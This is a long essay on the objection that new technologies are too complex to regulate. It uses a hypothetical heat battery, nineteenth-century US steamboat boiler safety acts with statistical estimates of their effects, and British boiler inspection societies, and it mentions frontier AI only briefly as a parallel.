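# The argument that a technology is too complex to regulate, from steam boilers to frontier AI

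## What the argument claims and how its answers can be tested

The complexity argument is the objection that a technology is too new, too opaque or too fast-changing for outsiders to write safety rules that work. Governments use such rules to set how thick the wall of a pressure vessel must be, how much smoke a chimney may emit or how often a lift must be inspected. People raised the objection over exploding steamboat boilers in the nineteenth century, and they raise it today over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

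Makers who say a technology is too complex to regulate often also object that a rule costs too much, interferes with their property, or exceeds the national government's power. These objections may be right, but a better understanding of the technology would not settle them. The early internet shows how easily the objections mix. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, recount the belief of the 1990s "cyber-libertarians" that governments could not regulate the internet. David Johnson and David Post published the best-known legal version of this belief in 1996, arguing that no state may bind people who live elsewhere and have no say in its laws. That objection would have applied even if governments had fully understood the internet's code.

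### The argument at its strongest

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives one of the fullest recent versions of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among individuals and that no central body can gather it. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need engineering facts about sensors and software, which are hard to get. They would also need to know how drivers in each town treat one another, how much risk each person will accept and what the local roads are like. People discover some of this only when they have to choose, so no survey could collect it beforehand, however good the computers.

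Dickinson adds that legislators who act early must guess where a technology is heading, and that a law based on a wrong guess tends to stay in force. US agencies must now follow so much procedure to make rules that they avoid reopening old ones, which lawyers call ossification. Large incumbent firms also have the most influence over the text. Dickinson would therefore leave most of the work to general law that predates the technology, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which courts apply case by case.

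Part of this is hard to answer, but Hayek's point is strongest against rules that dictate details and much weaker against rules that limit the harm and let each firm decide how to stay under the limit. Relying on the courts also has a drawback, since they mostly act after someone has been harmed. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that liability alone sometimes gives firms too little reason to behave well, with pollution as the usual example.

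### One product, five claims

In practice people who make the complexity argument may mean any of five things:

- nobody yet knows why the technology fails;
- only its makers understand it;
- technical change will overtake the rules;
- no single measure fits all its uses;
- makers cannot meet the proposed standard.

In a hypothetical case, manufacturers sell a heat battery, a steel cabinet of molten salt that charges on cheap electricity at night and warms a building by day. Some of the cabinets burst. A legislator proposes a safety law, and the manufacturers object.

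Suppose the makers say that nobody knows why the cabinets burst. Then someone has to do the research, which means collecting the burst cabinets, cutting them open, running new ones until they fail and getting owners to report trouble. Until that is done, a rule about wall thickness is a guess. But a new technology can have a familiar danger. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, admittedly in broad strokes. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new technologies caused less delay than newly discovered ways of doing harm. In Parson's account, governments coped fairly well with new machines that did harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing known pollutants. The long disputes came when scientists found that something people had thought benign did damage in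 a way nobody had recognised, as happened with car exhaust and smog. A heat battery with a new control system and an ordinary corrosion problem is therefore less of a mystery than its makers may suggest. Some precautions are also possible before the cause is known. The operators of nuclear plants and airliners added layers of backup without a full account of how accidents might unfold, and a regulator could keep heat batteries out of bedrooms while the research goes on.

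Now suppose the makers understand their product's risks well. Their engineers have temperature logs from ten thousand cabinets, while the ministry has none. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry. A public research programme would slowly rediscover what the companies already know. The better answer is shared expertise. The ministry could hire engineers, give them a right to see the logs, or put them on a committee with the makers' engineers to write the technical standard. But firms, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, have little reason to reveal what they know about how their conduct causes harm.

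A popular form of this claim is that politicians are too ignorant to regulate. Jang, in *We can't regulate AI*, replies that lawmakers can regulate a technology's effects without understanding its workings, and gives the example of the US Congress, which in 1887 required railway fares to be "reasonable and just" without any knowledge of steam engines. But a fare is a price. A law meant to stop boilers from bursting does need somebody who knows why they burst, even if that person never sits in the legislature. (The makers also cannot have it both ways. If nobody knows why a cabinet fails, then the makers do not know either.)

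The claim about overtaken rules is that technology changes faster than the rules written for it, which is known as the pacing problem. If the makers change the salt recipe every year, a rule naming the right steel for this year's salt will be useless in two years. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents evidence that the gap has widened because science has sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. In one of the book's examples, Congress tied legal duties to a particular standard for ozone in the air, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. The drafters could have foreseen from the statute's own text that the law would fall behind.

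The answer to the pacing problem is a rule that someone can revise. Lawmakers can give it an expiry date, order periodic reviews, or put broad principles in the statute and the detail elsewhere. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) favours combining a broad, technology-neutral statute with guidelines that a regulator can amend faster. But Marchant and colleagues report that legislatures often renew expiring rules without careful review, and principles can harden over the years until they work like detailed rules. Bennett Moses, a law scholar at the University of New South Wales, argues that neutral wording may treat existing technologies properly but does not keep working as technology changes, so the institutions around the statute matter more than its drafting. For heat batteries, that would mean giving a named body the duty and staff to reopen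 the table of steels every two years.

The next objection is that no single measure fits all uses, and revising rules quickly does not answer it. Heat batteries go into cottages, hospitals, greenhouses and canal boats. Three metres of clear space around the cabinet is easy to arrange in a greenhouse but impossible on a boat. The sensible answer here is a duty on management, which requires whoever runs the battery to work out what could go wrong on that site, choose precautions, keep records and show them to an inspector.

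Finally, the bill might say that no cabinet may leak within thirty years, and the makers might reply that no weld lasts that long. Someone other than the makers can test this factual claim by running accelerated trials or checking whether any competitor already comes close. In Parson's account, supporters of controls often lose the first rounds of such disputes and win later, as innovators demonstrate methods that work at moderate cost. Sometimes the weld really does fail, and a fair test must be able to show that. If a maker says instead that a thirty-year weld would add a third to the price, the objection is about cost rather than feasibility.

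### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing complicates all of these answers. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to steer, but nobody can say what harm it will do, because the effects appear only once many people use it. By the time the harm is plain, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A minister could demand almost any design for a heat battery while only fifty exist. Once two million sit in basements, everyone knows which weld fails, but replacing it is very expensive. The pacing problem makes this worse, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes, because slow institutions use up whatever time there is between the two stages.

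Parson thinks experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which nobody could ever regulate a technology in time. In the industrial democracies, controls usually arrived late and then caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Parson concedes that this counts as success only where the environment can recover from the harm done during the delay.

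Governments have not always waited to understand a technology before regulating it. Black and Murray contrast radio with the telephone. Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and by 1906 states were meeting in Berlin to regulate it because the airwaves have limited room. Copper wire had no comparable limit, and the United States did not regulate the telephone federally until 1910, although it dates from the 1870s. Black and Murray find that public safety is now the usual reason for requiring approval before sale. Officials' understanding of a device seems to have mattered less than whether it used up a limited resource or endangered people.

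A regulator can also take a middle course between acting early and acting late. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. They prove that an adaptive cap on how much the technology may grow per unit of time gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process looks like. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator can carry out without binding itself in advance. For heat batteries, this would mean allowing a limited number of new cabinets each year. The theorem holds inside a model, and a real regulator would first need a workable way to measure growth, which for heat batteries could be a count of cabinets.

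### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they bite: planning, acting or output.

A prescriptive rule fixes a design, a material or a procedure, such as a requirement that the cabinet wall be eight millimetres of a named steel. A performance-based rule fixes a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm, so any wall is allowed if the cabinet holds twice its working pressure for an hour. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document its work. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture introduced a management-based rule, which required meat and poultry plants to review each step of production, identify where they could control contamination, set their own limit at each of those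 points, and monitor and record the results. Inspectors review the plan and the records, and may take their own samples.

In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, performance-based rules work well when the regulator can measure the harm at a reasonable cost. Prescriptive rules are workable when firms resemble one another and use stable technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest when the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or keep changing. People describe these same conditions when they call a technology too complex to regulate, so much of the complexity argument, if true, supports management-based rules over the other kinds and leaves open whether to have rules at all.

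An obvious weakness of management-based rules is that a firm can write an impressive plan and ignore it. Massachusetts, for instance, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but did not require them to follow their plans. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce good results, but not reliably enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

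The label "performance-based" also needs care. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) shows that professionals use it both for a rule that sets a test to pass and for a rule that requires a safety management programme. The second kind of rule requires firms to do particular things but sets no level of safety they must reach. When an industry asks for performance-based regulation, it helps to ask what the firm would have to measure.

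### Whether an answer worked

To judge whether an answer worked, one needs to know the harm per unit of exposure, such as deaths per million flights or burst cabinets per thousand in use for a year. One then compares that rate with its earlier trend and, where possible, with the rate in a similar group that had no such rule.

Raw counts of bursts are misleading when the number of heat batteries is growing. If 10,000 heat batteries produce 40 bursts in one year and 100,000 produce 80 a few years later, newspapers will report that bursts have doubled, though the rate has fallen from 4 per thousand to 0.8. A falling rate isn't proof that a law worked, because the rate may have been falling already. Suppose it was 4.0, 3.2 and 2.6 in the three years before the law, dropping by about a fifth each year as makers gained experience. On that trend it would have reached 1.3 three years later without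 the law. If it actually reached 0.8, at most the difference of 0.5 is due to the law. If a neighbouring country with the same cabinets, the same earlier rates and no law got down to 1.1, something other than the law explains 0.2 of that difference, leaving 0.3. Comparing with a neighbour also helps avoid crediting the law with the improvement that usually follows an unusually bad year, which is when legislatures tend to act.

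Passing this test shows that a rule reduced harm, but not that it was worth having. Coglianese and Lazer note that an effective rule may still cost more than the harm it prevents.

The test is weakest for rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens on average once in twenty years, ten years without one will follow even a useless rule about 60% of the time. The National Academies accept that the effect of rules against already rare failures is inherently hard to assess, and Parson warns against treating a low death toll as proof of good management. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends tracking near misses and other warning signs, which is a partial remedy because these are common enough to count. It also found that claims for and against the various kinds of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

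Anecdotes are also a selective sample. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post, uses dangerous cars and the drug thalidomide to show industries repeatedly arguing that too little was known to regulate yet. Dickinson uses the printing press, magazines and the elevator to show the public repeatedly panicking over very little. Each collection shows the pattern its author was looking for. Dickinson's examples tend to be things people read or watched, so they are weaker evidence about machines that can explode. But disasters are easier to remember, because a boiler explosion leaves an inquiry and a death toll, while nobody records that an unregulated product hurt no one. A history built from famous episodes will therefore make the complexity argument look wrong more often than it was.

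It will also make the people who used the argument look more cynical than they were. Parson observes that when scientists first propose a new mechanism of harm, honest disagreement among them is to be expected, and that it mixes at once with advocacy from firms that have money at stake. The two can sound identical, and sometimes the same witness offers both. A firm's next actions usually show the difference, such as whether a firm that says nobody knows why its cabinets burst will hand them over.

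## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1871

American steamboats were an early case of a dangerous machine whose failures nobody could explain. Commercial service began on the Hudson in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came in June 1816, when the *Washington* blew up on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats exploded on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and the waters that feed them) and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed its main safety acts in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The 1838 act achieved little. Explosions fell sharply after the 1852 act, but historians disagree about how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

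### Why the boilers burst

James Watt ran his engines on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built engines that used much higher pressure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that these engines were crude but suited rivers where fuel was plentiful and capital and skilled labour were scarce.

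A typical western boat eventually carried up to seven boilers side by side. Each was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues inside carried hot gas from the fire, and the water around them kept the iron from overheating. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the exposed iron grew hot, weakened and could give way under a pressure it normally held. This was most likely at a landing, because the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The solution was a pump that worked while the boat stood still. Rivermen called it the "doctor", and it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

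Rivermen knew from experience that low water in a boiler was linked to explosions, but they did not know why. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into oxygen and hydrogen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that fresh water entering a boiler full of hot, dry steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. Many western steamboat men held that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, which implied that an engineer who raised steam slowly had little to fear. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, points out in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) that engineers quickly learned a great deal about the engine but very little about the boiler. They fitted safety valves and soft metal plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising.

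In 1817 the Philadelphia city council appointed a panel on boiler explosions. The panel could not establish their cause, yet still recommended two safety valves, one locked against tampering, and a strength test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, but Congress adopted both measures in 1852.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham sent two men, who got little help from owners or officers. He then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had begun its own inquiry but had no money for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist at the institute, estimated that a programme of tests would cost about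 $1,500, and the Treasury paid. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

The work ran from 1831 to 1836. One group built two small boilers and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. One was a glass cylinder fourteen inches long with brass ends, and the other was an iron cylinder three feet long, set in a brick furnace. To test the flashing theory, the experimenters injected water into hot, dry steam. The pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. They also showed that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, they fed steam gradually into test boilers until the boilers exploded, which disproved the belief that only a sudden rise in pressure was dangerous.

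The soft-metal plugs that French law already required on steamboats proved unreliable because steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy. Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that would conduct the heat but shield it from the pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how iron and copper behaved at high temperatures. The institute's reports recommended inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking them.

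The institute's work succeeded as research and cost very little, but few of the people who ran boilers heard about it. Langlois and colleagues note that the boiler report had a print run of only 500 copies, apart from the instalments in the institute's own journal, and that confusion about the causes of explosions persisted in the debates of the 1840s. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, made a new study at the Senate's request and included long abstracts of the institute's report. His study came out in 1849 in 10,000 copies, more than a decade after the institute had finished.

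### Who objected, and to what

Congress, rather than the owners, made the complexity argument most clearly. In 1832 a House committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a steamboat (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*). The committee then drafted a bill that would have required a pressure test every three months, at three times the permitted pressure, and made engineers keep the pump running while the boat was stopped. It did not champion the bill, and nothing came of it. In 1825 Treasury Secretary William Crawford had advised Congress that any law going beyond fines would only create more mischief (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*).

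The best-known objections from outside the Treasury and the committee concerned property and federal power. In the usual account, owners told Ingham's investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. Mashaw checked Ingham's letter and found a complaint about non-cooperation but no mention of that claim. The evidence about Senator Thomas Hart Benton is also thin. John Burke, a historian of technology whose 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" was long the standard account, wrote that Benton objected in 1833 that a Senate study of the problem might interfere with state sovereignty. Mashaw finds it far from clear what Benton meant. The Senate voted down Benton's proposal to send the matter to the Judiciary Committee, and arguments about federal power were noticeably absent when Congress passed the acts of 1838 and 1852.

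One practical reason for a national law was that most steamboat traffic crossed state lines. Several states had passed their own steamboat acts, starting with Alabama in 1826, but federal courts would not let Louisiana apply its rules to boats on interstate journeys.

### The act of 1838

In April 1838 all the boilers of the *Moselle*, a fast and crowded packet, exploded at once near Cincinnati. Nobody knows how many people died. White gives 81, Langlois and colleagues give 151, and Invention & Technology's figures imply more than 180. The Senate had passed a safety bill in January, and after the explosion the House agreed to legislate.

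The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The owner applied to a federal district judge, who appointed someone "skilled and competent" to examine the boilers and give an opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid the inspector five dollars. The act did not define soundness or prescribe any test.

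Edmund Burke's survey of customs officers ten years later, which Mashaw summarises, explains why this failed. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they appointed. Because boats travelled, owners could search different districts for the inspector who knew least about their boat's weak parts. Inspectors competed for the five-dollar fees, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

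The act relied heavily on punishment after the event. A crew member whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. Neither threat worked well. Prosecutors brought eighteen cases in the first decade and won nine, and six of the nine convicted defendants had all or part of their penalties remitted. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

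Some of the act's specific rules were wrong. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This relieved the pressure but did not restore the water, and Burke's informants thought that opening the valve by hand could in some circumstances cause an explosion. The act also required iron rods or chains in place of hemp steering ropes, which made boats so hard to handle that the U.S. Congress allowed hemp again in 1843. The committee of 1832 had been right to worry about how much Congress knew, at least for rules like these.

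Owners also protested, asking Congress in an 1840 petition to restore their rights. They argued that steamboats were becoming safer and that sailing vessels lost far more lives. Their complaint was about unfair treatment and did not depend on boilers being hard to understand. Later figures show that their claim about improving safety was largely true.

### The act of 1852

By 1848 inventors had patented more than four hundred safety devices, and Edmund Burke concluded that none would solve the problem of boiler explosions. He wanted trained and licensed engineers, heavier civil liability and pressure from insurers. Congress adopted the licensing but otherwise chose much closer regulation than he had proposed.

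East coast owners tended to oppose the new bill, and its opponents in Congress spoke of property rights and individual liberty. Western owners, whose boats exploded most often, wanted the inspection system changed and supported federal licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that a licence would have shifted some of the cost of training and selection, or stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified men. The bill had support from both parties and passed easily.

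The act that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 centred on a yearly hydrostatic test. An inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits under this test without exploding. For a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, the act allowed a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, which meant a test at 165. Inspectors were to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to that standard. The strain in the wall of a cylinder grows in proportion to its diameter, so a boiler 48 inches across with the same plates could carry only about 96 pounds. Low-pressure boilers, which were more common in the East, were tested at only one third above working pressure.

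This was a performance-based rule. A boiler either held the pressure or failed, regardless of anyone's theory of explosions. But the test measured the strength of cold iron on one day of the year, and a sound boiler could still run dry a week later. Congress therefore added prescriptive rules. Pumps had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues whether the boat was moving or not, which was also the aim of the forgotten bill of 1832. Boilers needed gauges, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Makers had to stamp their plates with the quality of the iron. Inspectors also examined engineers and pilots, gave them annual licences, and could revoke those licences for negligence.

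The act also changed the inspectors' incentives by paying them salaries. The statute still charged owners $20 to $35 a year according to tonnage, although Langlois and colleagues say that the government took over the cost of inspection from the owners. Owners now paid the customs collector instead of the inspector. An owner whose boat failed in one district could not get it passed in another until the defects were fixed.

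Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local inspectors. The President was to choose them for their knowledge and experience of steam navigation. They met at least once a year and could write further rules. They had issued a substantial set by the time the act took effect on the western rivers, on 1 January 1853, and they kept revising it through the decade. Congress had in effect dealt with its doubts about its own knowledge by leaving the details to people who had worked with boilers. But in 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with the owners of many boats.

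### What happened to the explosion rate

Official figures, repeated in newspapers in 1857, put the deaths at 1,571 in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. This comparison overstates the drop in deaths. Mashaw points out that the earlier figure came from newspapers and the later one from inspectors, and that in the late 1850s newspapers were still reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. Halving the earlier figure is a crude correction, but it would still leave a fall of about 60%.

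John Burke treats this improvement as the end of a failed experiment in leaving safety to owners. In his account, disasters and the efforts of scientists gradually persuaded a reluctant country that self-interest would not keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the unregulated system was failing. They divide the number of explosions on the western rivers by person-miles, the total distance travelled by all passengers and crew. This rate fell from an average of about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to 1829 to about 9 in 1847 to 1851, before the strict law existed. Traffic had grown so fast that newspapers were still full of reports of explosions even as each journey became safer.

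They then estimate what the laws added. Their regression, a method of fitting a line to data with several influences at once, has this form:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b₁ × year + b₂ × ln(age of fleet) + b₃ × ln(people per boat) + b₄ × D

D is 1 in the years 1853 to 1860 and 0 before, so b₄ measures any drop after the act that the other terms do not explain. The estimate is −1.049. Because the equation is in logarithms, this multiplies the rate by e^−1.049, or 0.35, a drop of about 65% in explosions per person-mile. The corresponding estimate for deaths is −1.755, a drop of about 83%. The coefficient on year is −0.176, which implies a fall of roughly 16% a year with the age and crowding of the boats held constant.

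A similar term for the act of 1838 was never statistically significant, so Langlois and colleagues left it out and did not print the estimates. This does not show that the act had no effect. In their yearly data, the rate averaged about 23 per billion in the five years before 1838 and about 10 in the five years after. Some of this drop was part of the general trend, and the known defects of the inspections make it hard to credit them with much of it. But the decline was less smooth than a fitted line suggests, and it could include a modest effect from the act.

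To check the result for 1852, Langlois and colleagues fit the equation to the years 1825 to 1851 alone and use it to project what would have happened without the act. The rates below are per billion person-miles.

| Year | Actual explosion rate | Expected without the act | Actual below expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 77% |
| 1854 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 41% |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 61% |
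| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 75% |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 68% |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 48% |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 42% |

Over the eight years, the actual rates add up to 63% less than the expected rates, close to the 65% from the regression. The gap narrows towards the end because the expected rate keeps falling while the actual rate levels off. If the old trend had continued without the law, boats would have reached the 1860 rate about four years later.

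Eight years is a short period, and these rates are based on few explosions. Multiplying the rates by the mileage gives about 47 explosions in all and only three in 1856. The published statistics for the 65% estimate imply a 95% confidence interval from about a third fewer explosions to about four fifths fewer, and even that assumes errors are independent from year to year. The equation also does not clearly separate influences that rose together. The coefficient for crowding is +4.1 in the main version and −15.0 when the years 1852 to 1860 are analyzed alone, and these cannot both describe how crowding affects boilers. Langlois and colleagues report a test for a change in the relationship after 1852, with a value of 5.31 against a threshold of 2.71. Their printed sums give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold.

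The timing does support the view that the 1852 act had an effect. When Langlois and colleagues move the break to 1848 or 1850, the effect is not statistically significant, and when they move it to 1854 or 1856, it is weaker than for 1852. But doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends were all spreading at about the same time. The act required gauges and a constant water supply, so some of this technical progress may have been due to the law. Langlois and colleagues give special credit to the hydrostatic test, but their model uses a single term for the whole act, so it cannot separate the effect of the test from that of the licences or the pumps. Ferries and tugs stayed under the weak rules of 1838 and could in principle have provided a better comparison, but the study does not use them.

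The paper also suggests that federal research may have improved safety more than federal rules did. This is plausible, but the regression does not test it. The break at 1850, just after the 10,000 copies went out, is the nearest thing to a test in the paper, and it shows no clear effect.

The explosion rate declined over a long period, which is hard to reconcile with Burke's picture of a system out of control. There is reasonably good evidence that the act of 1852 sped up the decline, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

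### The Evans safety guard

One part of the programme, the 1852 act's requirement for soft-metal alloys on the flues, went badly. The alloys were meant to melt and let steam escape when the boiler grew too hot. In 1854 the supervising inspectors banned any boiler in which steam pressed directly on the alloy, a weakness the Franklin Institute had found in the 1830s. The Treasury trusted the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which Cadwallader Evans, a son of the engine-builder Oliver Evans, had perfected in 1850. The guard used an alloy as a kind of thermometer and warned the engineer automatically.

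*The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) uses Treasury correspondence to describe what followed. The guard had sincere supporters. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who saw the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in 1850, wanted a law requiring every owner to carry one and offered to stand over any set of boilers that had it. Haldeman wrote that on the day of the explosion the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused to buy Evans's pamphlet on the subject, saying he understood his business. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the guard on hundreds of boats to protect against such engineers.

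The engineers hated the guards, calling them "humbug" and a threat to innovation, and resented losing control of their own machinery. In 1854 the chemist James Booth was still experimenting to find an alloy that would melt accurately, so the guards were going onto boats before their main component was ready. The engineers revolted openly in 1859, and the guard had been abandoned by the early 1860s. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well, but also argues that the dispute was about whose expertise should count. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was due to the alloy and how much to the engineers.

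The engineers were making a version of the complexity argument, that only the people who ran boilers understood them, and in this case they had some justification. The Treasury had backed one patented device. The supervising inspectors generally preferred to judge devices by their performance, and said that approving one did not exclude others that worked as well. Congress nevertheless continued to rely on melting alloys. In 1866 it set an upper limit of 445 degrees Fahrenheit for their melting point and required at least one additional locked safety valve on every steamer.

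### The *Sultana* and the act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. An estimated 1,700 died. That is about three times the number killed in all boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860, according to Langlois and colleagues' figures.

The *Sultana* disaster was a failure of enforcement and had little to do with ignorance of boilers. The boat was running with a badly repaired boiler and far more passengers than it could safely hold. The act of 1852 already forbade inspectors to approve an unsafe boiler and let them order repairs between annual inspections, but enforcement still depended on local boards, and corruption had weakened it.

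The act of 1871 placed the inspectors under a central authority, the Steamboat Inspection Service, and set uniform qualifications for them. It extended licensing to captains and other officers, let inspectors limit passenger numbers by the size of the vessel, and required every steamer to carry a pump strong enough to test its own boilers. Langlois and colleagues' series ends in 1860, so it cannot show whether central control made travel safer. The law still applied only to vessels, not to factory boilers.

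## Steam on land, 1854 to 1915: insurers, an engineers' code and the red flag law

Because a factory boiler, unlike a steamboat, stayed in one state, lawyers of the time read the Constitution as leaving its safety to that state. Most states were slow to act, even though the boiler makers' trade association campaigned for state inspection laws in five years between 1890 and 1896. It failed every time, according to Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*. Legislators answered that inspection would be a hardship for the makers and buyers of the portable boilers that drove farm machinery and oil wells. Meier counted 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896, against 157 in cities and towns, and complained that the strongest opposition came from the people who most needed inspection.

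Meier spoke for established makers, who stood to gain from a rule that shut out cheap competitors. But an objection about cost defeated them. Meier doesn't report anyone telling the legislators that boilers were too complex to inspect.

### The Manchester association

Private inspection was by then some forty years old. It began with William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who built boilers and gave evidence at inquests when other makers' boilers exploded. According to a Victorian biography of Fairbairn, reproduced by Electric Scotland, the cause was hard to establish because an explosion destroyed most of the evidence and often killed the people who knew most about the boiler, while the owners and managers had no wish to incriminate themselves. Juries heard explosions attributed to electricity, decomposed steam and other strange causes. Fairbairn held that every explosion had an ordinary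 mechanical cause and that regular examination would usually find the fault in time.

In September 1854 a meeting at Manchester Town Hall appointed a committee to set up a boiler inspection society, and by January 1855 it had enrolled 271 steam users. Members paid a subscription and elected an unpaid executive committee. The society's inspectors examined each member's boilers and sent the owner a written list of defects, which the owner was free to ignore. By the 1870s the society also guaranteed the boilers it approved. If one exploded, the society paid up to £300 for damage to the boiler and the property around it, but nothing for fire damage, injuries or deaths. In 1874 it had 2,689 boilers under inspection and an income of £5,236, or just under £2 a boiler, so an inspector's mistake could cost it a year's income from about 150 boilers.

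The society also investigated explosions across the country, including those of boilers it had never inspected, and printed the causes in monthly reports without naming the owners. An owner with two boilers might never see one fail, but someone who collects cases can see which parts fail most often and why. An engineer named Marten did this in records, available on Project Gutenberg, that sort 1,046 explosions by cause.

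Some questions needed experiments, and Fairbairn's colleagues refused to let the society pay for them. He got a grant through the Royal Society and the British Association instead, and used water pressure to crush iron tubes from the outside. The longer the tube, the less pressure it could stand. In most boilers, the internal fire tubes had only a third of the strength of the outer shell, though engineers had thought they were the strongest part. Fairbairn's remedy was to fit stiff iron rings around the tubes. Two rings made a 24-foot tube behave like three 8-foot tubes and roughly tripled its resistance.

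Fairbairn also had a political aim. In 1863 he told the French engineer Charles Combes that the founders had acted "in order to prevent Government interference". He wrote that official inspection was not always judicious and took responsibility away from owners. When Combes asked whether the law should fix the thickness of boiler plates, Fairbairn said no, because plates differed so much in quality. This is a sound complexity argument against that one prescriptive rule, but it does not extend to inspection, since Fairbairn's whole scheme assumed that a competent person could understand a boiler by looking at it.

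By Fairbairn's count, there had been three accidents in eight years among an average of 1,600 inspected boilers, or about 0.23 a year per thousand. Careful owners were probably more likely to join, so inspection may explain only part of this low rate. The society's chief engineer, Fletcher, reported that people outside it went on running old and dangerous boilers, and that about fifty explosions a year were still killing sixty to seventy people. The society opposed a bill that would have put every boiler under government inspection, and a parliamentary committee left the responsibility with owners in 1871. But the society had also begun to ask the Home Secretary for expert public inquiries after explosions, and by 1875 it wanted a tribunal with power to prosecute.

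In the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament required owners to tell the Board of Trade within 24 hours where a boiler had exploded, which part had failed and how many people it had hurt. The Board published its findings. Fletcher had complained that owners and makers always blamed the attendant for letting the water run low. Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade* attributed only 9 of 68 explosions in 1913–14 to ignorance or neglect by attendants, compared with 20 to corrosion and other deterioration and 19 to bad design or excessive working pressure.

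### Hartford Steam Boiler

A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting in 1857 to discuss science, and often talked about boilers. Some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. The company, now called HSB, explains that insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspection and also guaranteed that the inspection was good.

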